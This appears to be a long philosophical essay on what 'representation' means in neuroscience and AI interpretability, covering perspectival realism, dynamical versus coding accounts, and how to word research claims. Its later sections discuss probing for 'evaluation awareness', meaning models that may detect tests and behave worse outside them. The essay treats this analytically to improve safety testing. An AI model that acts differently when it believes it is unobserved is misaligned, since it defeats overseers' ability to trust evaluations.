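Water at room temperature has a viscosity, μ, of about 0.001 in standard units. If a plate slides at 1 metre per second over a film of water 1 millimetre thick, the speed changes by 1,000 metres per second per metre of depth, so the drag is about 1 newton per square metre. In statistical mechanics, water is a vast number of molecules, none of which has a viscosity, and Massimi counts the hydrodynamic claim that water has viscosity as false from that perspective. But molecules in a faster layer collide with and pull on those in a slower one, which transfers momentum between the layers. Physicists can therefore derive viscosity from the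 molecules' behaviour, so the claim passes an assessment from statistical mechanics.

### Chirimuuta's dilemma

The motor cortex dispute looks like a similar success, because supporters of each account have recovered the other side's main findings in their own models. Chirimuuta argues that it is not one. Her argument has five steps:

1. For a claim to be true in Massimi's stronger sense, scientists working in other perspectives must be able to endorse it.
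2. They can do this for the mathematics. The equations of coding and of dynamics support each other, as Beer and Williams found for their simulated agent.
3. They cannot do it for the interpretations. On one reading of the equations, the motor cortex codes movements. On the other, it generates patterns.
4. If the stronger notion of truth covers only the quantitative predictions, perspectival realism turns into instrumentalism.
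5. If it also covers the interpretations, the perspectives do not endorse each other's claims. One of them must then be truer than the other, and pluralism fails.

Chirimuuta uses "interpretation" to mean roughly whatever a model implies beyond its quantitative predictions. The two readings in step 3 lead to rival pictures of the mind. Someone who thinks the motor cortex codes movements will naturally see the whole brain as an information processor, while someone who thinks it generates patterns will naturally see the brain as a dynamical system, and may deny that explaining the mind requires internal representations. Chirimuuta thinks the models lend themselves to these philosophical views, even if few neuroscientists hold them.

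One could avoid the clash by not interpreting the equations. Beer and Williams nearly do this when they describe information theory and dynamical systems theory as tools, not as claims about "what's really going on". Massimi cannot do the same, because scientific realists hold that successful models reveal something about the underlying nature of things. Step 5 does not favor either side, however. Chirimuuta adds that nobody needs to know which perspective is truer, and that all the current ones may be equally far from the truth.

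The philosopher Margaret Morrison had already made a related charge about nuclear physics, which the encyclopedia summarises. Physicists use more than two dozen models of the atomic nucleus, many of them incompatible. The liquid drop model makes successful predictions while treating the nucleus as a classical object, though physicists know it is a quantum one. Morrison concludes that perspectivism about such models is instrumentalism under a new name. Her case is easier than the motor cortex in one respect, because physicists can say which assumption of the liquid drop model is false. Neuroscientists have no settled theory of the motor cortex that would let them make the same judgement.

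### Settling for less

Chirimuuta accepts the weaker notion of truth. She thinks the pluralism that remains possible is either instrumentalist or, better, Kantian. Immanuel Kant argued that we know things only as they appear to us, under conditions that our own minds supply. In her version, scientists use mathematical structures to impose order on a brain too complicated and changeable to describe in full, so it is no surprise that more than one structure works. The brain still limits which descriptions succeed, so she does not think that the resulting claims are fictions or that any claim is as good as another.

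This reasoning is less persuasive for an artificial network. A trained network with fixed weights does not rebuild itself as living tissue does, and a researcher can copy out every number in it. A Kantian could reply that nobody can understand a network from a list of a billion weights. That may be right, but complexity cannot be the whole source of the problem, because a researcher can work out the two-unit network entirely by hand and still ask whether unit 2 represents the latest input.

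Chirimuuta had already proposed her own version of perspectivism, haptic realism, in *Vision, Perspectivism, and Haptic Realism* (2016). It replaces the metaphor of sight with that of touch. Looking at an object seems to leave it unchanged, but feeling it involves handling it, and how we handle it depends on what we want to do with it. She later applied this view to neuroscience in a book, which Burnston reviews in *Mazviita Chirimuuta's The Brain Abstracted* (2024). As Burnston explains, researchers study simplified preparations and trained animals, and the patterns they find are reproducible but are partly products of that handling. We therefore cannot conclude from a successful model what the brain is like apart from that handling.

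Critics have questioned both Chirimuuta's metaphor and her realism. The encyclopedia notes that some modelling, as in parts of astronomy, doesn't seem to involve handling anything, and that her view may change the meaning of "realism" too much to deserve the name. Burnston objects that she treats scientific frameworks as more fixed and separate than they are. Neuroscientists now readily describe trajectories through state space as computations, combining ideas she keeps apart. He also points out that some of her claims seem to come from no framework, such as that the brain could not be a computer and that computers could not be conscious, although by her own account she can make such claims only from within one.

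The metaphor only partly fits artificial networks. A researcher can change a network's activity, observe the result and then restore the exact earlier state, which nobody can do with a brain. But the researcher's choice of inputs shapes the findings as much as it does in studies of brains. If the direction a decoder finds depends more on the wording of the prompts than on the model, that direction is a product of handling in Chirimuuta's sense.

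### Whether the two readings conflict

Step 3 is the most doubtful part of the dilemma. The claims that the motor cortex codes movements and that it generates patterns contradict each other only if someone adds that it does nothing else. A cash register can hold a total and also move its state along a line. Chirimuuta says that supporters of the dynamical perspective often, but not always, deny that neurons represent anything. She also allows that a supporter of coding could call the population's trajectories representations of movements, though she sees no reason to insist on this relabelling.

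Massimi's own example also suggests that the dilemma sets too high a standard. Statistical mechanics supports the claim that water has viscosity, but not the hydrodynamic picture of water as a continuous substance, which is false at the molecular level. If viscosity passes the test anyway, a dynamicist should be able to endorse a narrower claim about coding without accepting that the brain is an information processor. One such claim is that a network's position along some line changes with the evidence and determines its choice. It goes beyond predicted numbers because it describes how the network produces its choices, but it is far short of a theory of mind.

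The comparison with viscosity is limited because statistical mechanics explains why hydrodynamics works, whereas neither side of the motor cortex debate has explained the other's success from something more basic. Each side has only built a model in which the other's findings also appear.

Chirimuuta acknowledges in a note that she would find it harder to deal with work that merged the two perspectives in both mathematics and interpretation, but says she had not yet found any for the motor cortex. The latent processing units of Dinc and colleagues now come close to merging them, because a decoder can read the units' variables and those variables also follow a rule of their own. But the definition of these units does not determine which outside variables the hidden variables represent, so it merges the mathematics more fully than the interpretation.

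### Trajectories that represent

Some neuroscientists and philosophers already interpret dynamics in terms of representation. The Hopfieldian view is named after the physicist John Hopfield, whose networks store memories as attractors. On this view, regions of state space carry content, and computation consists of moving through such a space or transforming one space into another. The space explains thought and behaviour, while single neurons and their connections explain how the space arises.

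Defenders of this view require more of a representation than correlation. A representation must be about something, it must be able to be wrong and to occur without its usual cause, and the system must use it to produce behaviour. Activity that occurs only while an aeroplane is in sight would not qualify, but activity that also occurs while someone plans a flight might. The total in the cash register arguably meets these conditions, because it remains after the prices have gone, a disturbance can make it wrong, and the display depends on it.

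If the Hopfieldian account of reaching is right, the two sides of the motor cortex dispute have little to disagree about. While a monkey prepares to reach, the state of its neurons moves to a region that depends on the target and the shape of the planned movement. That state then starts the rotations, a second process that carries out the movement. On this account, the preparatory state represents the reach, but the rotations represent nothing. "Codes movements" and "generates patterns" would then describe successive stages of the same reach.

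A dynamicist could reply that the preparatory state merely causes the rotations, as the position of a released pendulum causes its swing. Showing that the state comes before the rotations does not answer this, since a mere cause would also come first. A defender of representations can more usefully cite, as signs of planning, that similar preparatory states occur in different sensory conditions and respond to errors. Even so, researchers assign content to a region of state space by checking which reach follows. The Hopfieldian view therefore shows that a dynamical description can include representations, but does not show that it has to.

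### Vehicles that share all their parts

The claim that a network represents several variables usually suggests that each variable has its own place in the network. Burnston, in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, calls a common version of this idea algorithmic homuncularism. It holds that separate parts of the brain carry separate contents, and that the causal steps between the parts match the steps of an algorithm. He thinks this is false of brain areas where most neurons respond to mixtures of variables.

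His first example concerns how monkeys choose between rewards. In a standard model, some cells in the orbitofrontal cortex represent the options and their values, and others use these signals to compute the value of the option chosen. Hunt and colleagues tested this with monkeys that chose between options with different rewards and costs. Some cells tracked the chosen value. The team then added a variable to the analysis that reflected how fast electrical activity across the whole population rose during a trial. Activity rose faster when the options were more valuable, and once the team took this into account, the chosen value no longer explained the cells' responses.

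Here a dynamical finding undercut a coding claim that would have passed an ordinary test of tuning. It did not undercut every coding claim, because the values of particular objects still explained the responses after the same correction. Rich and Wallis found another problem with the idea of separate stages. They gave monkeys a choice between two pictures with known rewards, and the neural population switched back and forth between activity patterns for the two values. When the values were close, it switched more often and the monkeys took longer to decide. The whole population seems to have compared the values over time, up to the moment of choice.

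Burnston allows that such an area may still represent something. He proposes that a system has distinct vehicles for several contents if changes in each content affect the system's dynamics differently and those effects result in the system performing its task. The vehicles can share every neuron. In the recurrent network that Mante and colleagues trained, every unit received information about motion, colour and context, yet each variable affected the path of the network's state differently.

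The philosopher Nicholas Shea had instead interpreted the same network as having three vehicles: one for the context, one with two dimensions for motion and colour, and one for the choice. Burnston asks why context, motion and colour should not share one vehicle with three dimensions, or why motion and colour should not each have a vehicle with one dimension. He thinks no fact about the network favours any of these divisions, because the analysis describes every variable in terms of the whole population's activity.

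His definition gives sensible results for the small examples. The cash register represents the total, because prices have a distinct effect on its state and the display depends on that effect. It does not represent the count, because the count changes the state but contributes nothing to the task. Unit 2 does not represent the latest input for the same reason. A dynamical analysis that includes the output can make these distinctions, but a decoder cannot. The definition therefore gives a dynamicist grounds to endorse a claim about representation. Chirimuuta thought such grounds were missing.

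Part of the difficulty is now deciding what counts as the task. A cash register has an obvious task, but for a model trained to predict text, almost any effect on the output might count as part of the task. The second condition is also unclear when a variable matters only some of the time. Burnston counts motion as tracked in both contexts, even though in one of them its effect fades out without influencing the choice. If a researcher applied the definition to each context separately, motion would probably not qualify in the context where it is irrelevant.

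Burnston claims only a limited realism. The vehicles he describes are closely tied to the environment and to action, and he leaves open whether people have anything in their heads that corresponds to a belief expressed in a sentence. He also allows that several algorithms may fit the same representations, with no fact about which is right. Méloux and colleagues found many perfect explanations of one XOR network, which would pose little problem for his view if they agreed about the effects of the variables.

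### The steam governor

Other dynamicists accept that the perspectives conflict and hold that the dynamical one is truer. Their best-known example is the centrifugal governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines in the eighteenth century. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged, weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward, and a linkage partly closes the valve that admits steam. The engine then slows, the arms drop, and the valve opens again.

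In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder compared Watt's governor with an imaginary one that does the same job by computation. The imaginary governor would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a correction and adjust the valve. It would need an internal symbol for the speed. Watt's governor doesn't work in separate steps like these, and van Gelder suggested that the mind may work more like Watt's governor than like a computer.

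Yet anyone could decode the speed from the arms. In the simplest version, with arms of length l hinged at the centre of a spindle that turns at a steady speed ω, the angle θ between the arms and the spindle satisfies

cos θ = g / (l ω²)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With arms 0.3 metres long, the angle is about 48° at 7 radians per second and 59° at 8. If decoding were enough, the angle would represent the speed.

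Van Gelder denied that it does. The formula holds only once the arms have settled, because they lag behind the speed while it is changing. More importantly, the speed and the angle affect each other at the same time. The equations for this mutual influence explain everything the governor does, and he thought that calling one quantity a stand-in for the other was too simple to capture the relationship.

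William Bechtel answered in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) that the angle does represent the speed, because the valve uses it that way. If someone lifts the arms by hand while the engine is running slowly, the valve closes as though the engine were running fast, because it responds to the speed only through the angle. The angle can represent the speed even though each affects the other, just as a thermometer still represents a room's temperature when someone uses it to adjust the heater.

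Bechtel and van Gelder agree about how the governor moves but disagree about whether calling the angle of its arms a representation explains anything further. Bechtel thinks it identifies what the arms contribute to regulating the engine, while van Gelder thinks the equations already cover that. Bechtel seems to have the better case for a device built to regulate speed, because it is hard to explain why the linkage connects the arms to the valve without mentioning speed. His argument is harder to apply to a trained network, where nobody designed the connections and a researcher must first find out which parts use which others.

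Later philosophers, including Anthony Chemero and Luis Favela, have continued to develop dynamical explanations of mind and behaviour that don't use representations. Chirimuuta thinks these explanations leave out the way brain states seem to be directed at things outside the brain, and can persist when those things are gone. When researchers used a brain-computer interface to disturb the relation between neural activity and movement, the motor cortex reorganised its activity until it had a new stable relation. She sees no obvious way to describe the apparent purpose of this change in dynamical terms. A dynamicist could treat learning as another dynamical process, in which the connections change more slowly than the activity. Training an artificial network works this way, but the equations include a measure of error, which is defined by what the network is supposed to achieve.

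### What survives a change of description

A realist might avoid the dilemma by looking for claims that hold in every acceptable description. For example, the distance between two towns does not depend on which way up someone draws the map. In the two-unit network, the joint decoding score, the eigenvalues and the effect of a push stay the same under any invertible linear change of axes. These quantitative results do more than summarize past observations. The statement that a push along unit 2's direction leaves the output unchanged describes the network's causal structure, and it would be true even if nobody made the push.

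This partly answers step 4. Chirimuuta divides what a model offers into quantitative predictions and interpretations, and causal claims don't fit neatly into either group. A dynamicist and a supporter of coding can both accept, as a fact about the network, that the output doesn't depend on unit 2. An instrumentalist could accept it too, as a reliable prediction. But a researcher can inspect everything in an artificial network, so it is hard to see what hidden reality the instrumentalist would be declining to describe.

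Results that change with the method can also be facts. The encyclopedia describes an argument by Anjan Chakravartty, who compares the findings of different models to the solubility of salt. Salt has a disposition to dissolve, and the conditions determine whether it does. It won't dissolve in water that is already saturated, for example, but we need not conclude that its solubility depends on a perspective. In the same way, unit 2 has a disposition to yield an R² of 0.75 for the latest input when the inputs are independent. A different score from correlated inputs would not contradict that result. Alexander Rueger makes a similar argument about models that seem to conflict, treating the properties they describe as relations.

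Both strategies still depend on the researcher's choices. A network has a disposition for every possible decoder and set of inputs, and most of these dispositions are of no interest. Invariance depends on which changes of description are allowed. For example, the joint score is not invariant under the exponential change considered earlier. If researchers allow any invertible map, the theorem by Sutter and colleagues applies. Under its assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task fits the network, so requiring invariance under all such maps would not distinguish the algorithms.

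It is also doubtful that a realism based on invariants is still perspectival. A critic in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that the realist parts of Massimi's later account are not perspectival, and that the perspectival parts need not be realist. This objection matters to a philosopher defending a middle position, but a researcher who wants to know whether the output depends on unit 2 can accept it and keep the result.

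### When agreement is evidence

Scientists often trust a result more when several independent methods lead to it. Philosophers call such a result robust. Early in the twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin compared estimates of the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. The estimates were close to one another, though they came from phenomena as different as the jittering of tiny grains in water and the blue of the sky. If molecules did not exist, this agreement would have been an extraordinary coincidence.

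The strength of this argument depends on the methods' error rates and on whether their errors are independent. Suppose two analyses each detect a representation in 80% of cases where the claim is true and in 20% of cases where it is false. By Bayes' rule, one positive result multiplies the odds of the claim by 0.8/0.2, or 4. If the errors are independent, two positive results multiply the odds by 16. A prior probability of 20% then rises to 50% after one positive result and 80% after two.

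Now suppose that half of each analysis's false positives come from a shared flaw, such as a confound in the data. When the claim is false, the flaw is present 10% of the time and makes both analyses positive. Otherwise, each gives a false positive independently with probability 1/9, which keeps its overall false positive rate at 20%. The chance that both are positive when the claim is false is then 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)², or about 0.11. If their true positives are still independent, two positive results multiply the odds by only 0.64/0.11, or about 5.8, and the probability that the claim is true rises from 20% to about 59%. Any number of analyses with the same flaw can multiply the original odds by at most 10.

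Coding and dynamical analyses often have much in common, and may use the same recordings, the same task and the same few principal components. Chirimuuta points out that laboratory conditions could partly explain the central findings of both accounts of the motor cortex. The monkeys repeat a small set of movements while harnesses hold the rest of their bodies still. This may make the neurons' tuning look more stable than it is in ordinary life. It may also explain why a few dimensions capture so much of the population's activity, as Surya Ganguli and colleagues have argued, although other researchers' results may count against this. If both suspicions are right, the simplicity of the experiments could explain why both analyses find the motor cortex fairly simple.

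Sometimes two analyses are bound to agree. In the two-unit network, a researcher can calculate the decoder's scores from the eigenvalues if the inputs are independent. Comparing the two can expose a mistake, but a match adds no independent evidence that the network represents anything. This mathematical connection lets one formalism support the other in Chirimuuta's second step, but it also limits how much their agreement can prove.

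An intervention usually adds more evidence, because it can fail even when the decoder and the dynamics both support the claim. But it can still share a confound with them. Suppose a safety tester has a decoder for evaluation awareness, and all the test prompts in the data are laid out like exams. An analysis of how the activity changes from layer to layer would probably separate the same prompts, even if the model were responding only to the layout. Swapping activity between an exam and a chat might also change the model's behaviour just because of the layout. Repeating the swap between two prompts with the same layout, only one of which is really a test, could count against the claim even if all the earlier results supported it.

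## What "represents" should mean in a report

Everyone who works through the two-unit network gets the same decoding scores, eigenvalues and effect of a push. They could still disagree about whether unit 2 represents the latest input, because they may expect different things of a representation. Philosophers and scientists have proposed several standards, and each leaves some choices to the researcher.

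### Information, usability and use

*Use and usability* sorts the existing definitions of "represents" into three levels without choosing one. At the information level, a state represents whatever it carries information about. At the usability level, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or be in a format the system could use. At the use level, the state must actually affect what the system does.

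Usability depends on what the researcher assumes about the decoder and the task. The signals that leave the eye contain information about which object a person is looking at, but a linear decoder cannot extract it, so by that standard the retina does not represent the object. The person's brain does extract it, so a researcher who takes the brain as the decoder would conclude that the retina does represent the object. The task matters too. The texture of a maze's walls is relevant to a rat only if it could climb out.

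The levels also differ in whether a representation can be wrong. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the image will reach to the wrong side of a cup. Their visual system still carries as much information about the cup's position as before, so nothing has gone wrong at the information level. A researcher needs one of the other levels to say that the representation is wrong.

Decodability together with a causal effect is the obvious standard for artificial networks, since researchers can test both, but passing both tests may not settle what the activity represents. The optic tectum, a region of the frog's brain, responds to small dark moving spots and triggers the frog's attempt to catch them. Researchers have known this for decades and still debate whether the activity represents "frog food" or "small moving objects". A direction can also pass both tests for unrelated reasons, as in the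 parasite-feature example, where the model only seemed to use a subject's gender to choose the verb.

The philosopher Rosa Cao, who co-wrote *Use and usability*, is more worried about mixing standards than about choosing a loose one. *What are representations for?* (Cao, 2022) lists at least four notions called "representation", including a person's thoughts and neural activity that varies with some variable. In the discussion *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* (Middlebrooks, 2025), Cao was content for neuroscientists to keep using the word for activity that has little to do with thoughts. The danger is that people will mistake a finding about such activity for an explanation of thought.

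### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions that philosophers widely accept and turns them into tests for language models:

- Information: a decoder can predict the variable from the activity with a small enough error.
- Use: if the researcher makes the activity less informative about the variable and leaves everything else it carries unchanged, the output gets worse.
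- Misrepresentation: the activity can be wrong about the variable. It is wrong for a given input if moving it toward the true value, and again leaving everything else unchanged, makes the output better.

"Less informative" means the decoder becomes less certain. Suppose a decoder gives a noun a 90% chance of being singular and a 10% chance of being plural, a prediction with an entropy of 0.47 bits. If the intervention changes the prediction to 60% and 40%, the entropy rises to 0.97 bits, so the activity has become less informative. Every decoder that could plausibly stand in for the rest of the network must become less certain, while decoders for other variables must give roughly the same predictions as before.

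Harding illustrates misrepresentation with an imagined error. The language model BERT, trained to judge grammar, rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suspects that BERT has represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher changes the activity until the decoders classify "waltzes" as a noun. If this does not make BERT more likely to accept the sentence, the explanation fails for that part of the network. Copying activity from another sentence would be a weaker test, because the researcher would have to assume that BERT had represented the word correctly there.

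The total in the cash register meets all three criteria. The count fails the second, because erasing it does not affect the display.

These tests leave several choices open. Harding does not fully specify which decoders are plausible stand-ins, and the choice can change the result. One common technique fits a linear decoder, deletes the directions it relies on, and repeats this until linear decoders fail. A nonlinear decoder may then still recover the variable. If the rest of the network can do the same, the network's output will not get worse, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the network does not use the variable. The researcher must also decide which other variables to hold steady and how much change in them to tolerate. Harding accepts that representation therefore comes in degrees, with a threshold that depends on what the researcher wants to explain. If two variables are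 so closely correlated that nobody can change one without changing the other, there may be no fact about which of them the activity represents.

The criteria also require a measure of how good an output is. A grammar task has one, but a safety test may not. For instance, it is unclear whether a model's answers would be better or worse if it could no longer detect that it was being tested.

### Four kinds of evidence

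Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, offer a way to sort the evidence for a representation instead of a pass mark. Let s be the variable of interest, r the activity, and n any other variables. Three of their four dimensions are ratios of information measures:

sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

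Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about the variable that the activity removes. Specificity is the share of the activity's variation that the variable accounts for. Invariance is 1 if, once the variable is known, the other variables provide no further information about the activity. Invariance here concerns changes in the inputs, such as the lighting on a face, and not whether a decoding score stays the same when the axes are rotated. The remaining dimension, functionality, is whether later processing uses the information. Establishing that requires interventions, because statistics alone are not enough.

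Whether a unit seems to represent a variable can depend heavily on which other variables the researcher includes, as an invented example shows. Suppose a unit in a language model is 1 for prompts laid out like exams and 0 for prompts laid out like chats. Half of the prompts are tests. 90% of the tests look like exams, and 90% of the ordinary prompts look like chats. The unit's sensitivity to whether a prompt is a test and its specificity are both 0.53. A researcher who never considered layout might report that the unit represents being tested. Once layout is included as n, invariance is 0, because layout explains all the variation in the unit that the prompt's purpose does not. Among prompts with the same layout, the unit carries no information about purpose.

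If every test looked like an exam and every ordinary prompt looked like a chat, the unit's sensitivity would be 1, but its invariance would be undefined because the formula would divide zero by zero. Such a dataset cannot show which variable the unit tracks, however many prompts it contains.

Pohl and colleagues also describe intersection information, a measure that helps when a variable is decodable and causal for unrelated reasons. It counts only the information about the variable that the activity and the behaviour share. Because the measure is statistical, it complements an intervention but cannot replace one.

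### What the word is for

Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, thinks that philosophers should start by asking what the word "representation" helps scientists do, rather than what property makes something a representation. Richmond's answer is that the word lets scientists use the structure of something familiar as a model of something they are trying to understand.

One example is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that calculated astronomical relationships. Researchers say that one part, a pin in a slot, represents an irregularity in the Moon's motion. From that description, they know what to compare the part's movements with and how it should move if they are right. They can make the comparison without deciding whether the device represents the Moon in a philosopher's sense.

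In the same way, someone who says that the cash register represents the total can use arithmetic to predict what it will do. Items priced at 2 and 4 should leave the state at the same position along the total's direction as items priced at 1 and 5, and they do. The researcher chooses the model, but the register determines whether its predictions come true. This is a sensible account of why the word "represents" is useful, and Richmond regards it as realist. But several models may fit the same network, as they did for the network that computed XOR, so someone reading a report can't tell from the word alone which predictions the author had in mind.

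Applied to unit 2 and the latest input, the proposals give different answers:

| Standard | Does unit 2 represent the latest input? |
|---|---|
| Information | Yes |
| Usability | Yes, if the decoder may be linear and the latest input counts as relevant |
| Use | No |
| Harding | No, because it meets Information but not Use |
| Pohl and colleagues | No single answer: it is sensitive to the latest input but not functional |
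| Richmond | Only if saying so helps to explain something, and it does not help to explain the output |

### The case for using the word less

If specialists can reach different answers about two units, other readers may not know what "represents" means. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, tested how 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers apply the word. Each participant read about experiments in which part of a brain responded to pictures of things such as faces, then rated six descriptions of that response from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

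The psychologists and neuroscientists tended to accept that the activity "responds to" the pictures, "processes" them and "carries information" about them. Their average answer for "represents" was "neither agree nor disagree", with answers clustered around the middle rather than split between two opposing camps. Yet when asked directly, the overwhelming majority of participants said that cognition involves representations.

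Favela and Machery also varied the stories. Whether the response came from one neuron or a whole brain area made very little difference. Showing that the area belonged to a larger network for recognising faces had no detectable effect on the scientists' willingness to say "represents". Psychologists were more willing to say it when the area responded only to faces and not also to houses, but the effect for neuroscientists was too small to be significant. When a face area responded once to a house, both groups tended to deny that it had misrepresented anything. Use and misrepresentation, two of Harding's three criteria, therefore seem to have little influence on how these scientists apply the word.

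Favela would prefer to abandon the term, but the survey is not strong enough evidence for that. Its stories were short, and a careful scientist might have been unsure because they gave too little evidence, not because the concept is vague. The stories were also about brains, so researchers who study language models might answer differently. Richmond (2023), in a commentary, calls the survey's conclusion premature. Favela and Machery themselves later suggested that vagueness might be useful. In Middlebrooks's discussion, Favela compares the word to "gene", whose loose meaning may help molecular and behavioural biologists talk to each other.

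Readers are likely to agree on what an author is claiming with "carries information", and less likely to agree on "represents". It therefore makes sense to use "carries information" in a report whenever it adequately describes the evidence.

### How to word a claim

A report can reduce the disagreement by giving the facts that all of these standards draw on. The reader first needs to know what the researcher measured:

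- the variable, including the labels, since "black" and "mine" gave different results for the same Othello network
- the activity, including the layer and the moment, and how the researcher chose them
- the inputs, including anything else that varied along with the variable
- the class of decoders
- the baseline, such as an untrained network or a control task

Four statements should then stand separately, because the evidence for one may not support the others.

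1. What is decodable: the score on held-out data, next to the baseline.
2. What is used: what the researcher changed, how the output changed, and whether an equally large random change had the same effect.
3. What is invariant: which changes of axes, wording or data the result survived, and which it did not.
4. What is interpretation: anything that goes beyond the results, such as the choice between two labels that fit equally well, or words like "knows".

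If nobody has tested one of these, the report should say so. It should also name another kind of analysis the researcher tried, even if it failed, and a result that would make the researcher withdraw the claim. Williams and colleagues suggest looking for such results in the network's errors on unusual inputs. Different algorithms tend to fail in different ways, so these errors can count against a claim about how the network works.

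Once a report has stated those facts, it can use "represents" as shorthand. The word is most useful when it means that the variable can be decoded from some activity, and that changing this activity changes the output in the way we would predict from the variable. If a variable passes only the decoding test, it is accurate to say that the activity "carries information about" it.

### Rewording a claim about the two-unit network

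Take the claim "the network represents its current input". A version that follows the procedure would be:

After 20 independent random inputs, a linear decoder that reads both units recovers the latest input with an R² of 0.76. A decoder that always outputs the average scores 0. The score follows from the update rule, which halves unit 2's value at every step. Most of the information about the latest input is in unit 2, but changing unit 2 never changes the output. The latest input affects the output only through unit 1, which adds it to the other 19. These results hold for any invertible linear change of axes, but the decoding score would differ for shorter or correlated sequences.

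The original claim suggests that the network does something special with its latest input. The longer version corrects that impression. It contains no interpretation, so it doesn't need the word "represents". It also makes clear that the statement about use would be false if changing unit 2 changed the output even once. The two equations rule that out here, but it could happen in a trained network.

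### Rewording a claim about being tested

In 2025, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* concluded that current models have internal representations that distinguish tests from real use. A safety tester who takes this to mean that models know when they are being tested, and act on it, has a reason to distrust good behaviour in any test. The sentence on its own does not say which inputs, activity or decoder it is based on. The later study by Heidari and colleagues, which found a similar distinction in six models, can provide those details. For their results, the claim might read:

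In six language models, a direction calculated from 16 pairs of prompts separated honesty benchmark prompts from chat log prompts, with an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer (guessing gives 0.5). Adding the direction to a model's activity made the model mention tests more often. However, a prompt's score along the direction hardly correlated with whether the model mentioned a test unprompted. The score also depended on the layer and on which part of the prompt the activity came from. The benchmark and chat prompts differ in many ways besides their purpose, so the direction may track another of these differences. These results do not show whether the direction affects how often a model refuses harmful requests.

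The report should also say that its authors would withdraw the claim about purpose if the separation disappeared among prompts with the same layout and subject. This could well happen, because Devbunova's first decoder labelled ordinary requests as tests when they looked like benchmark problems. If the authors compared models, they would also have to test many wordings of the prompts, because Noël found that the wording could reverse the comparison.

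The words "aware" and "knows" belong under interpretation. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, discuss a similar problem with decoders that seem to detect whether a model takes a statement to be true. The statements labelled "true" may be largely the same as those "widely believed by experts", so the decoder could be tracking either. Even a state that tracks truth and guides the output might not be a belief. People sometimes accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it, as when a builder assumes a beam is weak to be safe. Unlike belief, which should change only with the evidence, acceptance changes with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede doubt that decoders can make such distinctions and recommend studying behaviour across many contexts.

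Similarly, a direction might track "this is a test", "this is hypothetical" or "this resembles what people call a test". *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, an abstract for a 2026 conference talk, gives a general reason to take the last possibility seriously. Language models learn from human-written text, so their internal states may represent how people describe the world instead of the world itself. A researcher could check for this last possibility with a real test unlike those people usually write about. If the direction didn't detect it, "resembles what people call a test" would be the better label.

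The reworded claim is a reason to run more tests with carefully matched prompts. It does not justify treating a low score along the direction as proof that a model cannot tell it is being tested, or a high score as proof that its good behaviour is an act.

### Whether such wording is too cautious

Separating the statements often makes a claim bolder, even though it adds qualifications. "This model represents that it is being tested" is compatible with almost any behaviour. An afternoon's work could disprove the claim that "deleting this direction will raise the model's compliance with harmful requests from 5% to 15%". A safety team can also do more with the second claim, so the qualifications need not stop people from acting on a warning.

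A tester can act on results before the evidence justifies the word "represents". Suppose the results leave a 30% chance that a model behaves worse outside tests. Releasing such a model would cause a loss of 10 units, and further testing would cause a loss of 1. The expected loss from releasing the model untested is 0.3 × 10 = 3, so further testing is worthwhile if it has more than a one in three chance of catching the problem if it exists. This result is the same whether or not anyone calls the activity a representation.

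Information that a model doesn't use may deserve a warning too. *Use and usability* points out that a standard based on use leaves out states that will matter only after further learning. Someone might memorise a foreign phrase by its sound, for example, and only later learn what it means. A language model might carry information about being tested that has no effect now but that it could come to use after further training. A report can include this risk without exaggerating it by stating separately what is decodable and what is used.

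A better objection is that looser language is useful because researchers from different fields need shared words before they agree on definitions. In Middlebrooks's discussion, Machery says that scientists tend to ignore definitions imposed on them or soon change them. Cao gives temperature as an example of a concept that the scientists using it did make precise, though Machery replies that this took hundreds of years. The procedure for wording a claim avoids this difficulty because it does not require everyone to adopt one meaning. Researchers can go on saying "represents" in conversation, in titles and in early hypotheses, as long as they separately state the results that a decision depends on.

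Many researchers may already be more cautious in print than in their own thinking. *Use and usability* reports a small, informal poll of poster visitors at a 2024 conference. The visitors said which level they had in mind when they thought about representations and which they relied on in publications. Some thought in terms of use but published in terms of usability, others thought in terms of usability but published in terms of information, and nobody reported the reverse. This suggests that authors often know which of their claims the evidence supports, but readers can't tell from the word "represents" alone.

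The extra length is a drawback because a report that covers hundreds of directions in a language model cannot give each one a paragraph. It could define "decodable" and "used" once, list the scores in a table, and save the full wording for the few claims someone will rely on when deciding whether to release the model.
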